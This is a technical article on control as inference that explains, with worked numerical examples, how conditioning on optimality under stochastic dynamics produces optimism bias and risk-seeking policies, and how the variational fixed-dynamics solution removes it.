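# Optimism bias when a policy is derived by conditioning on optimality under stochastic dynamics

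## Policies, dynamics and the optimality variable

Control as inference is a family of methods that treat decision-making as a probability problem. They start with a probability model of everything that could happen during a task, condition on the task having gone well, as if this had been observed, and use Bayes' rule to work out which actions are then likely. The resulting action probabilities form the policy, the rule for choosing actions. This works as intended when every action has one certain result, but when outcomes are random, conditioning on success makes good luck look more likely along with good choices, so the policy can accept gambles that lose on average. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this error optimism bias.

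### Agent and environment

In a decision problem, an agent chooses actions and an environment responds. For a commuter on her way to work, the state, s, is whatever matters for what happens next, such as her location and the time. An action, a, is something she can choose, such as the bus or the bicycle. The reward, r(s,a), is a number that scores the choice. Hers is −1 for every ten minutes of travel, so a thirty-minute trip scores −3. (Engineers often use a cost instead, which is a reward with its sign reversed.) A trajectory, τ, is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, here one morning from front door to desk. A policy, π(a|s), is the agent's rule for choosing, which gives each action a probability in each state. If she takes the bus four mornings out of five, her policy at the front door puts 0.8 on the bus and 0.2 on the bicycle.

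The dynamics, p(s'|s,a), are the probabilities that the environment moves to state s' after the agent takes action a in state s. The commuter chooses the bus, but its arrival time depends on traffic, which she cannot control. Dynamics are deterministic when each action has exactly one possible result in each state, as when pressing a switch turns on a lamp. They are stochastic when an action can have several results in the same state, as when the same bus takes fifteen minutes on Monday and forty on Tuesday.

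The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, starting from an initial state s₁:

p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where the expectation is over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. Many treatments also discount later rewards by a factor γ. The formulas here omit γ because, as Levine (2018) shows in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, one can include the discount in the dynamics by adding a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step.

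### Conditioning on success

Nothing in the product above mentions reward. To bring it in, the construction attaches an extra yes/no variable to every step, the optimality variable Oₜ, and stipulates that

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ,aₜ) ∝ exp(r(sₜ,aₜ)/β)

Here β is a positive number that divides the reward, so a smaller β makes differences in reward count for more. In the diagram of the model, arrows run from each state and action to the next state and to Oₜ. Levine compares this layout to a hidden Markov model, which can be used to infer unseen words from recorded sound. The optimality variables take the place of the sound, and one infers the actions by assuming that these variables all equal 1.

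Levine acknowledges that the exponential may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as a modelling assumption, chosen so that the result matches a form of reinforcement learning already in use, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its policy random.

The probability of O = 1 can equal exp(r/β), rather than just be proportional to it, only if no reward exceeds zero, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The commuter's rewards already meet this condition, but a shop's reward of +5 for a sale does not. With β = 1, it would give O = 1 a "probability" of about 148 and O = 0 a negative one. Subtracting the largest possible reward c fixes this by replacing exp(r/β) with exp((r − c)/β), as *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) does. This works only if rewards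 have an upper bound.

Subtracting c from the reward at every step does not change the result if all trajectories have the same number of steps T. It multiplies every trajectory's weight by the same factor, exp(−Tc/β), which cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the sum of the weights. If some episodes end early, the subtraction penalises long episodes more than short ones, so one should either pad the short episodes to full length or subtract a single constant from each episode's total. Both Levine and Rawat also point out that the probability reading is optional. One can drop the optimality variable and use exp(r/β) as a weight on each state and action, in which case rewards may be positive and the weights need only have a finite sum.

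Write O = 1, without a subscript, for the event that every optimality variable equals 1. Each Oₜ depends only on its own state and action, so the separate factors multiply, and the exponents add up to the total reward R(τ). Let π₀ be the prior policy, the action probabilities before any reward comes into account: the commuter's habit, or, for a language model, the pretrained model. Bayes' rule then gives the trajectory posterior:

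p(τ | O = 1) ∝ p(s₁) × ∏ₜ π₀(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) exp(r(sₜ,aₜ)/β)

The normalising constant, Z, is the average of exp(R(τ)/β) over trajectories drawn from the prior. The method uses the action posterior, p(a|s, O = 1), as its policy. This is the probability of each action in each state, given optimality. It depends only on the optimality variables from the present step onwards, because the current state contains all the relevant information about the past.

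Levine's tutorial gives every action equal prior probability, so π₀ drops out of the formula. This loses no generality, because adding β log π₀(a|s) to the reward accounts for a non-uniform prior. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, keep the prior policy explicit and prove the corresponding result for costs.

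Suppose for now that the bus always takes thirty minutes and the bicycle twenty, with rewards of −3 and −2. With β = 1 the bus has weight 0.8 × e⁻³ ≈ 0.040 and the bicycle 0.2 × e⁻² ≈ 0.027, so the action posterior puts about 0.60 on the bus and 0.40 on the bicycle. Subtracting the maximum reward changes the rewards to −1 and 0 but doesn't change these probabilities. The bicycle's probability is 0.93 with β = 0.25 and 0.22 with β = 10, which is barely above its prior of 0.2. In this deterministic case the posterior behaves as one would want. It takes each feasible trajectory's prior weight into account, shifts probability from worse trajectories to better ones, and puts nearly all of it on the best one as β shrinks. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the search for the single most probable trajectory in this case as a shortest-path problem.

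### What β trades against reward

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p, as the average under q of the logarithm of their ratio:

KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is zero only when q and p agree, and it is infinite if q gives probability to an outcome that p rules out. For example, if a commuter usually takes the bus with probability 0.8 and the bicycle with probability 0.2, and she switches to an even split, the divergence of her new policy from her old one is 0.22, using natural logarithms.

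The trajectory posterior is the answer to an optimisation problem with this quantity in it. Let p₀ be the prior distribution over trajectories and q any other distribution over them. Expanding the definitions gives

E_q[R(τ)] − β KL(q‖p₀) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p(τ|O = 1))

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when q is the trajectory posterior. The posterior therefore maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the prior, which is why β is also called the KL coefficient. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) bases its method on the same optimisation, written as minimising a cost. In one of its test problems, ten hunters on a large grid can each take a hare, worth 2, or cooperate to catch a stag, worth 10, and their prior policy is to wander at random. When the KL coefficient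 is 10, all the hunters go for hares, but when it is 0.1, they cooperate to hunt stags, except for a few who start too far away to reach one in time.

The identity holds for every distribution q over trajectories, and that includes distributions that no policy could bring about.

### What "optimal" means here

The variable's name can be misleading. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) stresses that the action posterior is "optimal" only because it is conditioned on O = 1, not because it was derived by minimising a cost function. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) defines a state and action as optimal if the best policy, which the agent does not yet know, would visit them, and argues that an exponentiated reward is not the probability of that event. Treating it as one can produce arbitrarily poor posteriors, and agents that do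 so can fail in simple tasks that require long exploration.

This seems right, but it concerns agents that are still learning about their environment. Optimism bias is a separate fault that appears even if the agent knows the dynamics perfectly. For that case it is enough to follow *Reinforcement Learning* and treat p(O = 1|s,a) as a non-negative weight, and to ask whether the resulting distribution is a good guide to action.

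### Why people wanted it, and where it came from

The attraction was partly practical, because once a control problem has the form of a posterior, the many approximate inference methods already built by statisticians and computer scientists all apply to it. Kappen and colleagues tried this on a block-stacking puzzle. Exact inference for four blocks on six positions over eleven steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory, while an approximate method produced apparently good plans for forty blocks on eight positions over eighty steps. The construction also yields policies that randomize sensibly. In a version of the puzzle where the first block could equally well go left or right, the solution gave the two moves equal probability, whereas a conventional planner would have to break the tie. Levine considers this spreading of probability over good actions a natural strategy for exploration. One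 can also infer the reward from the behaviour of someone assumed to be acting well. Rawat describes finding the policy and recovering the reward as two queries to the same model.

The idea goes back to 1960, when, as Levine recounts, Rudolf Kalman showed that his algorithm for estimating the state of a noisy linear system also solves the problem of controlling such a system when costs are quadratic. *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control* (2021) credits Emanuel Todorov with the general form of this duality between posterior distributions and value functions (the expected reward still to come from each state).

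Todorov's models, published from 2006 onwards, have no separate actions. As *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains, the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and incurs a KL penalty for departing from the "passive" dynamics, which describe how the system moves without control. Bert Kappen had reached a similar result in 2005 for continuous-time systems with Gaussian noise, and *Optimal Control as a Graphical Model Inference Problem* connects the two approaches. Its optimal solution is the passive dynamics multiplied by the exponentiated negative cost and normalised, which has the same form as the trajectory posterior without the actions.

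In these models the controller acts by changing the dynamics, so a shift in the dynamics is not an error. Problems arise when the same formula is used where the agent has only limited control over the transitions. Rawlik and colleagues state explicitly that the formula gives usable controls only if some policy can produce the transition probabilities it requires, and that in general no such policy exists. Their counterexample is a single-step problem with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, where the control can change the mean outcome but not the variance.

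Marc Toussaint's work is closest to the version above. His 2009 paper keeps actions and dynamics separate and uses the model for planning. His 2012 paper with Rawlik and Vijayakumar starts from a binary "task" variable with an exponentiated cost and builds the posterior on an arbitrary given policy. Brian Ziebart approached the subject through reward inference. His 2010 thesis sets up the model with weights alone in place of optimality variables, and Levine shows that Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method is equivalent to the fixed-dynamics solution, in which only the action probabilities may differ from the model. A remedy for the bias was therefore published eight years before Levine's 2018 tutorial, which made the subject widely known, put these approaches into one notation and said plainly where exact inference goes wrong.

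### The environment inside the prior

The source of the optimism bias is visible in the formula for the trajectory posterior. The formula multiplies the prior by the reward term, and the prior contains the environment dynamics as well as the policy.

When the commuter's bus runs in traffic, the prior probability of a quick morning by bus is the probability that she takes the bus times the probability of a clear road. Conditioning on O = 1 multiplies this product by exp(R(τ)/β), whether her choice or the traffic made the morning good. A morning on which the bus ran through empty streets therefore gains weight, which raises the posterior probabilities of both the bus and empty streets. She can choose to take the bus more often, but she can't control the traffic, so the posterior overestimates the chance of a clear road.

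*Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the point with a lottery in which O = 1 means the player wins. Conditional on O = 1, the player bought a ticket and the ticket won, both with probability 1.

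## How exact conditioning tilts the environment along with the actions

The lottery has one step, so a single use of Bayes' rule gives the action posterior. In a longer episode, chance enters at every step, and luck near the end changes how good the early decisions look. Computing the posterior therefore starts at the last step and works backwards.

### The backward recursion

Let R be the total reward from the present step to the end, and let m(s,a) be the average of exp(R/β) when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the prior policy afterwards. Let m(s) be the same average when the prior policy also chooses the present action. If exp(r/β) is a probability, m(s,a) is the chance that every optimality variable from the present step on equals 1. Levine calls these quantities backward messages.

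At the last step only one reward remains, so m(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/β). Averaging over the prior policy turns the message for an action into the message for a state:

m(s) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) m(s,a)

One step earlier, the message for an action combines the present reward with the messages of the states that may follow:

m(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/β) × Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) m(s')

Messages can be astronomically large or small, so it helps to convert them back into units of reward with V(s) = β log m(s) and Q(s,a) = β log m(s,a). The two equations become

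V(s) = β log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log E[exp(V(s')/β)]

where the expectation runs over next states from p(s'|s,a). The second equation is the log-mean-exp backup. Bayes' rule then gives the action posterior as the prior policy times a ratio of messages:

p(a|s, O = 1) = π₀(a|s) m(s,a)/m(s) = π₀(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

Levine and Rawat sum over actions in the formula for V instead of averaging. This adds β times the logarithm of the number of actions at each step, which doesn't change any decisions if every state has the same number of actions and all episodes have the same length.

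When an action has only one possible next state, the expectation has a single term, so the logarithm undoes the exponential and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), the usual rule for deterministic planning. When several next states are possible, the usual rule is the expected-value backup, r(s,a) + E[V(s')]. By Jensen's inequality, as Rawat notes, the log-mean-exp is never below the expected value, and the two are equal only if all the possible next states have the same V.

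The equation for V applies the same operation over actions that the equation for Q applies over next states. It makes sense for good options to dominate among actions, because the agent can choose them, but the agent can't choose the next state. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) derive the same backup in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* and describe it as optimistic about the dynamics. Levine points out that one next state with a very high value can dominate the backup even when other states are likely and terrible.

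### The tilted dynamics

The same messages give the probability of each next state, given the action and given that the rest of the episode was optimal:

p(s'|s,a, O = 1) = p(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')/β) / E[exp(V(s')/β)]

Conditioning on optimality tilts the dynamics by multiplying the probability of each next state s′ by a factor proportional to exp(V(s′)/β). The present reward cancels because all the next states share it. If one next state's V is 0.69β higher than another's, its probability relative to the other doubles. Next states that were impossible stay impossible.

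Suppose the commuter's bus takes fifteen or forty minutes with equal probability, giving rewards of −1.5 and −4. With β = 1, the tilted probability of the fast trip is 0.92. The log-mean-exp value of the bus is −2.11, which corresponds to a trip of 21 minutes, while the true average is 27.5 minutes.

The initial state tilts in the same way:

p(s₁|O = 1) = p(s₁) exp(V(s₁)/β) / E[exp(V(s₁)/β)]

If half of all mornings are dry, with V = −2, and half are snowy, with V = −4, then 88% of the mornings in the posterior are dry. This doesn't affect her choice on a given morning, because the action posterior conditions on the state she is in. But it distorts any average taken over posterior trajectories, because dry mornings are overrepresented.

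Exact conditioning also tilts discounting when discounting is modeled as a chance that the episode ends early, with no further reward. If γ = 0.99, β = 1 and the rest of the trip has a value of −3, conditioning raises the chance of ending now from 1% to 17%, because the commuter then avoids the remaining travel.

The trajectory posterior is the product of a tilted initial state distribution, the action posterior and the tilted dynamics. Running the action posterior as a policy keeps only that factor, because the real environment supplies the initial state and dynamics without the tilt. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, warns against confusing the states in successful trajectories with the states the resulting policy visits, because the former depend partly on "lucky draws" that the policy can't reproduce. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated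 Dynamics Belief* (2022) derives the exact posterior with a reference policy and a temperature, as here, and then forces the posterior's dynamics to match the real ones so that the inferred policy is meaningful in the actual environment.

### Luck at a KL price

There is another way to read the log-mean-exp, which explains why the bias takes the form it does. Let p be the true distribution over next states, p* the tilted one, and q any distribution that gives no probability to impossible states. The identity for whole trajectories also holds for a single transition, with V in place of the total reward:

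E_q[V] − β KL(q‖p) = β log E[exp(V/β)] − β KL(q‖p*)

The best choice is again the posterior, q = p*, so

β log E[exp(V/β)] = max over q of { E_q[V] − β KL(q‖p) }

Exact conditioning therefore gives the same values as a different decision problem, in which the agent chooses an action and then the distribution of its outcomes, with a penalty of β times that distribution's KL divergence from the true one. Levine describes this as giving the agent some control over the dynamics, and observes that an agent with even a little such control would reasonably use it to remove the unlikely but extremely bad outcomes of risky actions.

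Making an outcome with true probability p certain gives a KL divergence of log(1/p), and so a penalty of β log(1/p). With β = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for an even chance, 2.3 for a one-in-ten chance and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million chance. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the reward. For example, a ticket that gives a reward of 20 with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing has an average reward of 0.00002, but its log-mean-exp value is 6.2, which is roughly 20 − 13.8.

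The size of a disaster also has little effect. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of test problems for algorithms that learn from human demonstrations or feedback, includes a task called RiskyPath. A safe route takes two steps to a goal worth 1. A risky action reaches the goal in one step half of the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The task tests a common model of demonstrators, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. This model implies that a demonstrator has enough control over the environment to follow any high-reward trajectory with high probability.

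The effect is large even if we ignore the time saved. If the two routes are equally likely under the prior, the safe route has weight exp(1/β) and the risky one has about half that, because the −100 branch adds almost nothing. A policy that follows the action posterior therefore takes the risky route one time in three, for an average reward of about −15.8. Changing −100 to −1,000,000 would leave that probability at one third, and so would reducing β. The log-mean-exp value of the risky route is only 0.69β below that of the safe one, so a modest advantage elsewhere would rank the risky route higher. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same two rewards and finds that the model gives the risky path the higher probability when the discount factor is small enough, although the safe path always has the higher expected return. The primer also shows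 that as the return of one trajectory grows, its probability under the model approaches 1, even if no policy could achieve this.

Model-based methods can also end up with tilted dynamics. *Mismatched No More* (2021) trains an environment model and a policy together on one objective. When outcomes are random, the best model for that objective differs from the real environment because it samples each trajectory in proportion to its true probability times its return. The weight is the return instead of its exponential, but it favors good outcomes in the same way. Rewards collected in this model overestimate the true return, so the method uses an augmented reward, which restores a valid lower bound.

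### A safe payment or a gamble

In a small example, an agent chooses once between a safe and a risky action, with β = 1 and a uniform prior policy. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, so its average reward is −0.4. Because exp(r) exceeds 1 for positive rewards, it serves here as a weight instead of a probability.

| Trajectory | Reward | Prior probability | Weight exp(reward) | Posterior probability |
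|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.50 | 2.72 | 0.1519 |
| Gamble and win | 5 | 0.05 | 148.41 | 0.8296 |
| Gamble and lose | −1 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.0185 |

The last column is the prior times the weight, divided by the total, 8.945. Adding the two lower rows gives the probability of gambling under the action posterior, which is 0.848. Of these gambles, 97.8% win, although the true win rate is 10%.

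The recursion gives the same result. Q is 1 for the safe action and log(0.1 × 148.41 + 0.9 × 0.37) = 2.72 for the gamble. Raising the chance of a win from 0.1 to 0.978 lifts the gamble's average reward from −0.4 to 4.87, and subtracting the KL penalty of 2.15 leaves 2.72.

The mean reward under the trajectory posterior is 4.28. When the agent runs the action posterior in the real environment, it gambles just as often but wins only one time in ten, and its average reward is 0.152 × 1 + 0.848 × (−0.4) = −0.19. The prior policy, which tosses a coin between the two actions, averages 0.30. Conditioning on optimality has made the agent worse off than it was before it took the rewards into account. (The fixed-dynamics solution gambles with probability 0.20.)

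The KL divergence of the trajectory posterior from the prior is 2.09. The change in the action probabilities contributes 0.27, and the tilted win rate contributes the other 1.82. Using the whole divergence to measure how far the policy moved would overstate the movement almost eightfold.

### How the bias depends on β

Outside control theory, the log-mean-exp is called the entropic risk measure. It comes from expected utility theory, in which a person values a bet by the average utility of its payoff. With the utility function exp(x/β), each extra unit of payoff adds more utility than the one before. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) explains the measure as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money that gives the same utility as the bet. For a person with this utility and β = 1, the gamble above is worth a sure payment of 2.72.

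For a random payoff X, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives

β log E[exp(X/β)] = E[X] + Var(X)/(2β) + terms of order 1/β²

*Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* gives this expansion for costs. The second term is a premium for variance that shrinks to zero as β grows, leaving only the average. The gamble has a variance of 3.24, so at β = 10 the formula gives −0.4 + 0.16 = −0.24, and the exact value is −0.21. At β = 1 the formula gives 1.22 and the exact value is 2.72, so the formula is unreliable when β is small compared with the spread of the rewards.

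At the other extreme, as β approaches zero, the value approaches the highest payoff that has a nonzero probability. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) proves this and gives an example in which a strategy that ends in a payoff of either 40 or 0 has a value of 40 in this limit. Outcomes with probability zero don't count, even if the rules of the game allow them.

| β | Log-mean-exp value of gambling | Probability of gambling | Posterior chance that a gamble wins | True average reward of the policy |
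|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.85 | 0.997 | above 0.999 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.848 | 0.978 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.517 | 0.691 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.452 | 0.269 | 0.37 |
| 10 | −0.21 | 0.470 | 0.168 | 0.34 |
| Very large | −0.40 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.30 |

When β is below about 2.1, the log-mean-exp ranks the gamble above the safe payment, and the policy does worse than the prior. Above that value the policy does better than the prior, but only slightly, because a large β keeps the policy close to the prior. No β in the table gets near the 1.0 the agent could get by always playing safe.

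Lowering β is the normal way to make a policy pursue reward harder. When outcomes are random, though, a β close to zero brings the action posterior close to a policy that picks the action with the best possible result. The probability of that result affects the choice only when actions tie.

Some algorithms lower β as they learn. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) studies a method that infers control inputs and re-estimates the weight on cost, the counterpart of 1/β, after each round. As the average cost falls, this weight rises and the method becomes more risk-seeking. According to the paper, control as inference is inherently risk-seeking and can favor trajectories that violate the dynamics.

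The same paper lists optimism as a benefit of inference-based control because it encourages exploration, and *Mismatched No More* suggests that an optimistic model may speed up learning. Both benefits are plausible when the agent is still finding out how its environment behaves, because it would learn how rarely the gamble wins by trying it a few times. They don't apply to the example above, where the agent knows the odds from the start.

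### How the premium adds up over many steps

If the luck at each step is independent of the luck at the others, the log-mean-exp values of the steps add, and so do their premiums, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Ten gambles in a row have a true average of −4 and a log-mean-exp value of 27.2. Given that the agent gambles all ten times, the posterior probability of ten wins is 0.80, while the true probability is one in ten billion.

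This accumulation doesn't make the agent's behaviour worse when it faces the same choice in every round, since it gambles with probability 0.848 each time. The accumulation causes harm when one option contains more random steps than another. For example, a route might have ten steps, each adding a normally distributed reward with mean −0.1 and variance 1. The expansion is exact for normal distributions, so with β = 1 each step is worth −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 and the route is worth 4. Exact conditioning ranks the route above a guaranteed reward of 3, although the route loses 1 on average. Small amounts of noise that are harmless in any one step can therefore attract the agent to long, uncertain paths.

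The optimism bias is larger when luck persists across rounds. Suppose that a single draw settles all ten gambles, so that the agent wins either every time or never. The true average is still −4, but the log-mean-exp value rises from 27.2 to 47.7, because the log-probability penalty for a one-in-ten event now applies once instead of ten times. The variance of the total, which appears in the expansion, is also ten times larger than when the rounds are independent.

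None of this shows up as an inconsistency in the calculation. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes the entropic risk measure as the only risk measure that admits a dynamic programming decomposition, meaning that it can be computed backwards, step by step, as in the recursion above. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) adds that, for an agent that maximises this measure, one policy can be optimal for every subproblem at once. A programmer who implements the log-mean-exp backup will therefore get a recursion that converges on coherent values, but the action with the highest value may not be the one with the highest average reward.

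### What the action posterior does improve

That question concerns the average of exp(R/β), the exponential utility. At the gamble's real odds, switching from the prior policy to the action posterior raises this average from 8.95 to 13.28 but lowers the average reward from 0.30 to −0.19.

Russo proves that this improvement is general for episodes that end in either success or failure. If the new policy takes each action with the probability it had in successful episodes, its success rate from every state is at least as high as the old policy's. He extends the result to graded outcomes between 0 and 1 by letting each trajectory succeed at random with a probability equal to its outcome. Dividing the exponential weights by the largest one makes them fit this scheme. A winning gamble then always counts as a success, the safe action succeeds 1.8% of the time, and a losing gamble succeeds 0.25%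 of the time. The success rate rises from 6.0% under the prior to 8.9% under the action posterior.

Russo's result also identifies the cause more precisely. Suppose that the success probability is a linear function of the reward, running from 0 for a reward of −1 to 1 for a reward of 5. The safe action then succeeds one time in three and the gamble one time in ten. Conditioning on success gives a policy that gambles with probability 0.23 and earns 0.68 on average, more than double the prior's 0.30. The environment still tilts, and every gamble in a successful trajectory is now a winning one. But the actions improve, because a success rate that increases linearly with reward rises exactly when the average reward does. The policy takes bad gambles when random outcomes are combined with an exponential weight. The bias is mild when β is large because exp(R/β) is nearly linear when R/β is small.

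The action posterior improves the exponential utility but doesn't maximise it, since an agent that always gambled would reach 15.17. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* identifies an objective that the posterior does optimise, at least in a limiting case. For β = 1 and a uniform prior, the objective is to minimise (1/η) log E[exp(ηC)], where C is the total cost plus the sum of log π(a|s) along the trajectory. The policy is risk-averse when η is positive and risk-seeking when η is negative. As η falls towards −1, the best policy approaches the action posterior. At exactly −1, all policies that give every action some chance score the same, because the factor exp(−log π) cancels the probability with which the policy takes each action.

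The exponential is the right weight in some problems. Fu and colleagues replace rewards with the log-probability that a chosen event occurs, and one of their formulations requires the event to occur at a specified time. In that formulation, exp(Q(s,a)) is the probability of the event if the agent takes action a and then follows the prior policy, and averaging over next states is the correct way to compute it. An agent that needs 5 by tonight to settle a debt, and gains nothing from any smaller sum, should take the gamble. The gamble is a mistake only for an agent that wants the highest average reward, which is the usual objective in reinforcement learning.

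## The variational solution that holds the dynamics fixed

An agent that wants the highest average reward in a random environment needs a different calculation, which variational inference provides. Variational inference approximates a probability distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Statisticians usually use it when the exact distribution is too hard to compute. The gamble's exact posterior took only a few lines of arithmetic, but the restriction is still useful because it can exclude every distribution over trajectories that the agent cannot produce.

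### The restricted family and the lower bound

The family consists of all distributions of the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

In the variational family, the initial-state and transition factors equal the true ones, and only the policy π is free. Each distribution in the family therefore describes what would happen if the agent ran some policy in the real environment. Fu and colleagues impose the same restriction, and *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) describes it as the agent's belief that it can influence the dynamics only by acting.

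The identity from the first section holds for every q, including these:

E_q[R(τ)] − β KL(q‖p₀) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p(τ|O = 1))

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is at most β log Z. When exp(r/β) is a probability, Z is the probability of the evidence, O = 1, so statisticians call the left side an evidence lower bound. Raising this bound is equivalent to bringing q closer to the trajectory posterior in KL divergence.

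Now write out the KL divergence from the prior. Both q and p₀ contain the factor p(s₁) and all the factors p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ), so these cancel in the ratio:

log(q(τ)/p₀(τ)) = Σₜ log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ))

Only the action probabilities remain, and the bound becomes

E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − β KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ)) ) ] ≤ β log Z

The bound is the expected total reward minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from the prior policy, summed over the steps. If the prior policy is uniform, the KL divergence in each state equals a constant minus the entropy of the policy, which measures how random it is. Maximising the bound then means maximising expected total reward plus β times the policy's entropy summed over the steps, which is the form Levine derives.

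Levine notes that the objective for exact conditioning contains the logarithms of the transition probabilities, which make it hard to optimise without a model of the environment. These terms cancel in the bound, so an agent can estimate the bound by running its policy, adding up the rewards and comparing its own action probabilities with the prior's.

A variational method does not by itself remove the optimism. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses Levine's variational family, but also considers a simpler factorisation that leaves the transition factor free. The best transition factor then shifts probability towards high-value next states, as exact conditioning does.

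### Deriving the policy backwards

To find the best member of the family, start at the last step. In state s the agent picks a distribution over actions to maximise its average reward minus the KL charge. Define

V(s) = β log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β)

and let π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp((r(s,a) − V(s))/β). Then for any π,

Σₐ π(a|s) r(s,a) − β KL(π(·|s)‖π₀(·|s)) = V(s) − β KL(π(·|s)‖π*(·|s))

The right side is largest when π = π*, where it equals V(s). So far this matches exact conditioning, because no random transition remains.

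One step earlier, the agent takes action a, collects r(s,a) and arrives in some state s', from which the best it can do is V(s'). The bound is an average over trajectories, and q draws the next state from the true probabilities whatever the policy is. The action is therefore worth r(s,a) plus the plain average of V(s'). The choice among actions has the same form as at the last step, with Q in place of r, and repeating the argument back to the first step gives

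Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

V(s) = β log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

The second and third equations match those of exact conditioning. In the first, the expected-value backup has replaced the log-mean-exp backup, β log E[exp(V(s')/β)].

The log-mean-exp arises when the variational distribution can shift probability toward favorable outcomes, subject to a KL penalty. The restricted family fixes the outcome probabilities at their true values, so the backup uses E[V(s')] instead. The soft maximum over actions remains because the agent can choose its actions.

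For the commuter whose bus takes fifteen or forty minutes with equal probability, the value of the bus falls from −2.11 to its true average of −2.75. Against a bicycle that always scores −2, and with her habit of taking the bus four times in five, the policy takes the bus with probability 0.65, compared with 0.78 under the action posterior. The value of the noisy ten-step route that averages −1 also falls, from 4 under exact conditioning to −1. If the prior is evenly split between that route and a guaranteed 3, the probability of taking the route falls from 0.73 to 0.02 at β = 1.

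Rawlik and colleagues derived this recursion in 2012 for costs and an arbitrary prior policy. They also gave a version that learns from single observed transitions, which works because the value of one sampled next state is an unbiased estimate of the average value. The logarithm of an average of exponentials has no such simple estimate, and a small sample will usually miss a rare outcome that the average depends on.

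### The gamble with its real odds

In the example of a sure 1 against a one-in-ten chance of 5, Q is 1 for the safe action and −0.4 for the gamble. With β = 1 and a uniform prior, the weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67, so the policy gambles with probability 0.198 and has an expected reward of 0.72. Exact conditioning gave the gamble a weight of 15.17, which is the arithmetic mean of the weights of winning and losing. The fixed-dynamics weight of 0.67 is their geometric mean, which a rare large value affects much less.

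| β | Probability of gambling, fixed dynamics | Average reward, fixed dynamics | Average reward, action posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.92 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.430 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

As expected, lowering β now moves the average reward toward 1, the reward for always playing safe. At β = 10 the two methods give nearly the same results, because the variance premium is small.

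The policy at β = 1 still gambles one time in five because of the prior, not because of optimism about the odds. Always playing safe would incur a KL penalty of 0.69 and give an objective value of 0.31, while the chosen policy has a penalty of 0.20 and an objective value of 0.53.

The fixed-dynamics solution's average reward is never lower than the prior policy's, a guarantee the action posterior lacks. The bound is average reward minus a KL penalty. The prior's penalty is zero, so its bound equals its average reward, here 0.30. The solution has the highest bound in the family, so its bound is at least 0.30, and its average reward before the penalty is higher still. Rawlik and colleagues prove more generally that any policy other than the prior has a lower expected cost than the prior if its bound is at least as high.

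### The gap that no policy can close

The bound for the gamble is 0.72 − 0.20 ≈ 0.527, while the log evidence is log Z = log 8.945 = 2.191. By the identity, the gap of 1.66 equals the KL divergence from the solution to the trajectory posterior.

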